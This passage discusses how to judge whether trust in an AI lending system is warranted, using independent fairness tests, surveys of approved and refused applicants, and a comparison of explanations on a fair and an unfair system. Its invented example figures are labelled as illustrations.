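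In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They found that the papers concentrated on technical qualities such as robustness and transparency, and paid much less attention to the institutions around a system. They also call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. A lender has this kind of power over its applicants when it chooses the measure, runs the test and announces that it has passed.

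Despite these objections, fairness tests can support trust if someone independent chooses the measure in advance and checks the places and groups where a failure would do the most harm. Even then, a pass supports trust in only one aspect of a system, and a lender should not present it as a reason to trust everything else the system does.

### Telling warranted trust from unwarranted trust

Trust is warranted when the system, and the institution using it, would do what people trust them to do. An assessor can start by asking specific questions about trust instead of general ones. For example, applicants could estimate how many of every 100 people in their own group who would repay a loan are approved. The invented lender approves 80. If people in group B typically say 50, they trust the lender too little on this point, and if they say 95, too much. With a real lender, the assessor could compare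 the answers only with an estimated range.

The assessor should survey refused applicants as well as customers and report their answers separately, because the decision strongly affects their ratings. Surveying some applicants before they know their result would also help. The assessor can ask separate questions about the model, the lender and the appeals process to find out what people distrust, then check each answer against the relevant records, such as how often appeals succeed.

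To find out whether an explanation informs people or merely reassures them, the assessor can test it on a fair system and an unfair one. These invented results show the difference:

| System that people see | Trust with no explanation | Trust with explanation 1 | Trust with explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses good risks equally often in both groups | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Refuses good risks twice as often in group B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

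Explanation 1 raises trust in the fair and unfair systems by the same amount, so it would help an unfair lender as much as a fair one. Explanation 2 helps people tell the systems apart. The two explanations would score the same in a study of the fair system alone. For loan officers, the equivalent test is whether an explanation leads them to follow more correct recommendations and fewer incorrect ones.

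A lender should aim for a close match between what people expect and what it does, even when that means less trust. If it aimed for high average trust instead, it would prefer whichever explanation was more reassuring. If an audit finds a large gap and group B trusts the lender less after it publishes the finding, the loss of trust is warranted, and the lender should respond by closing the gap.
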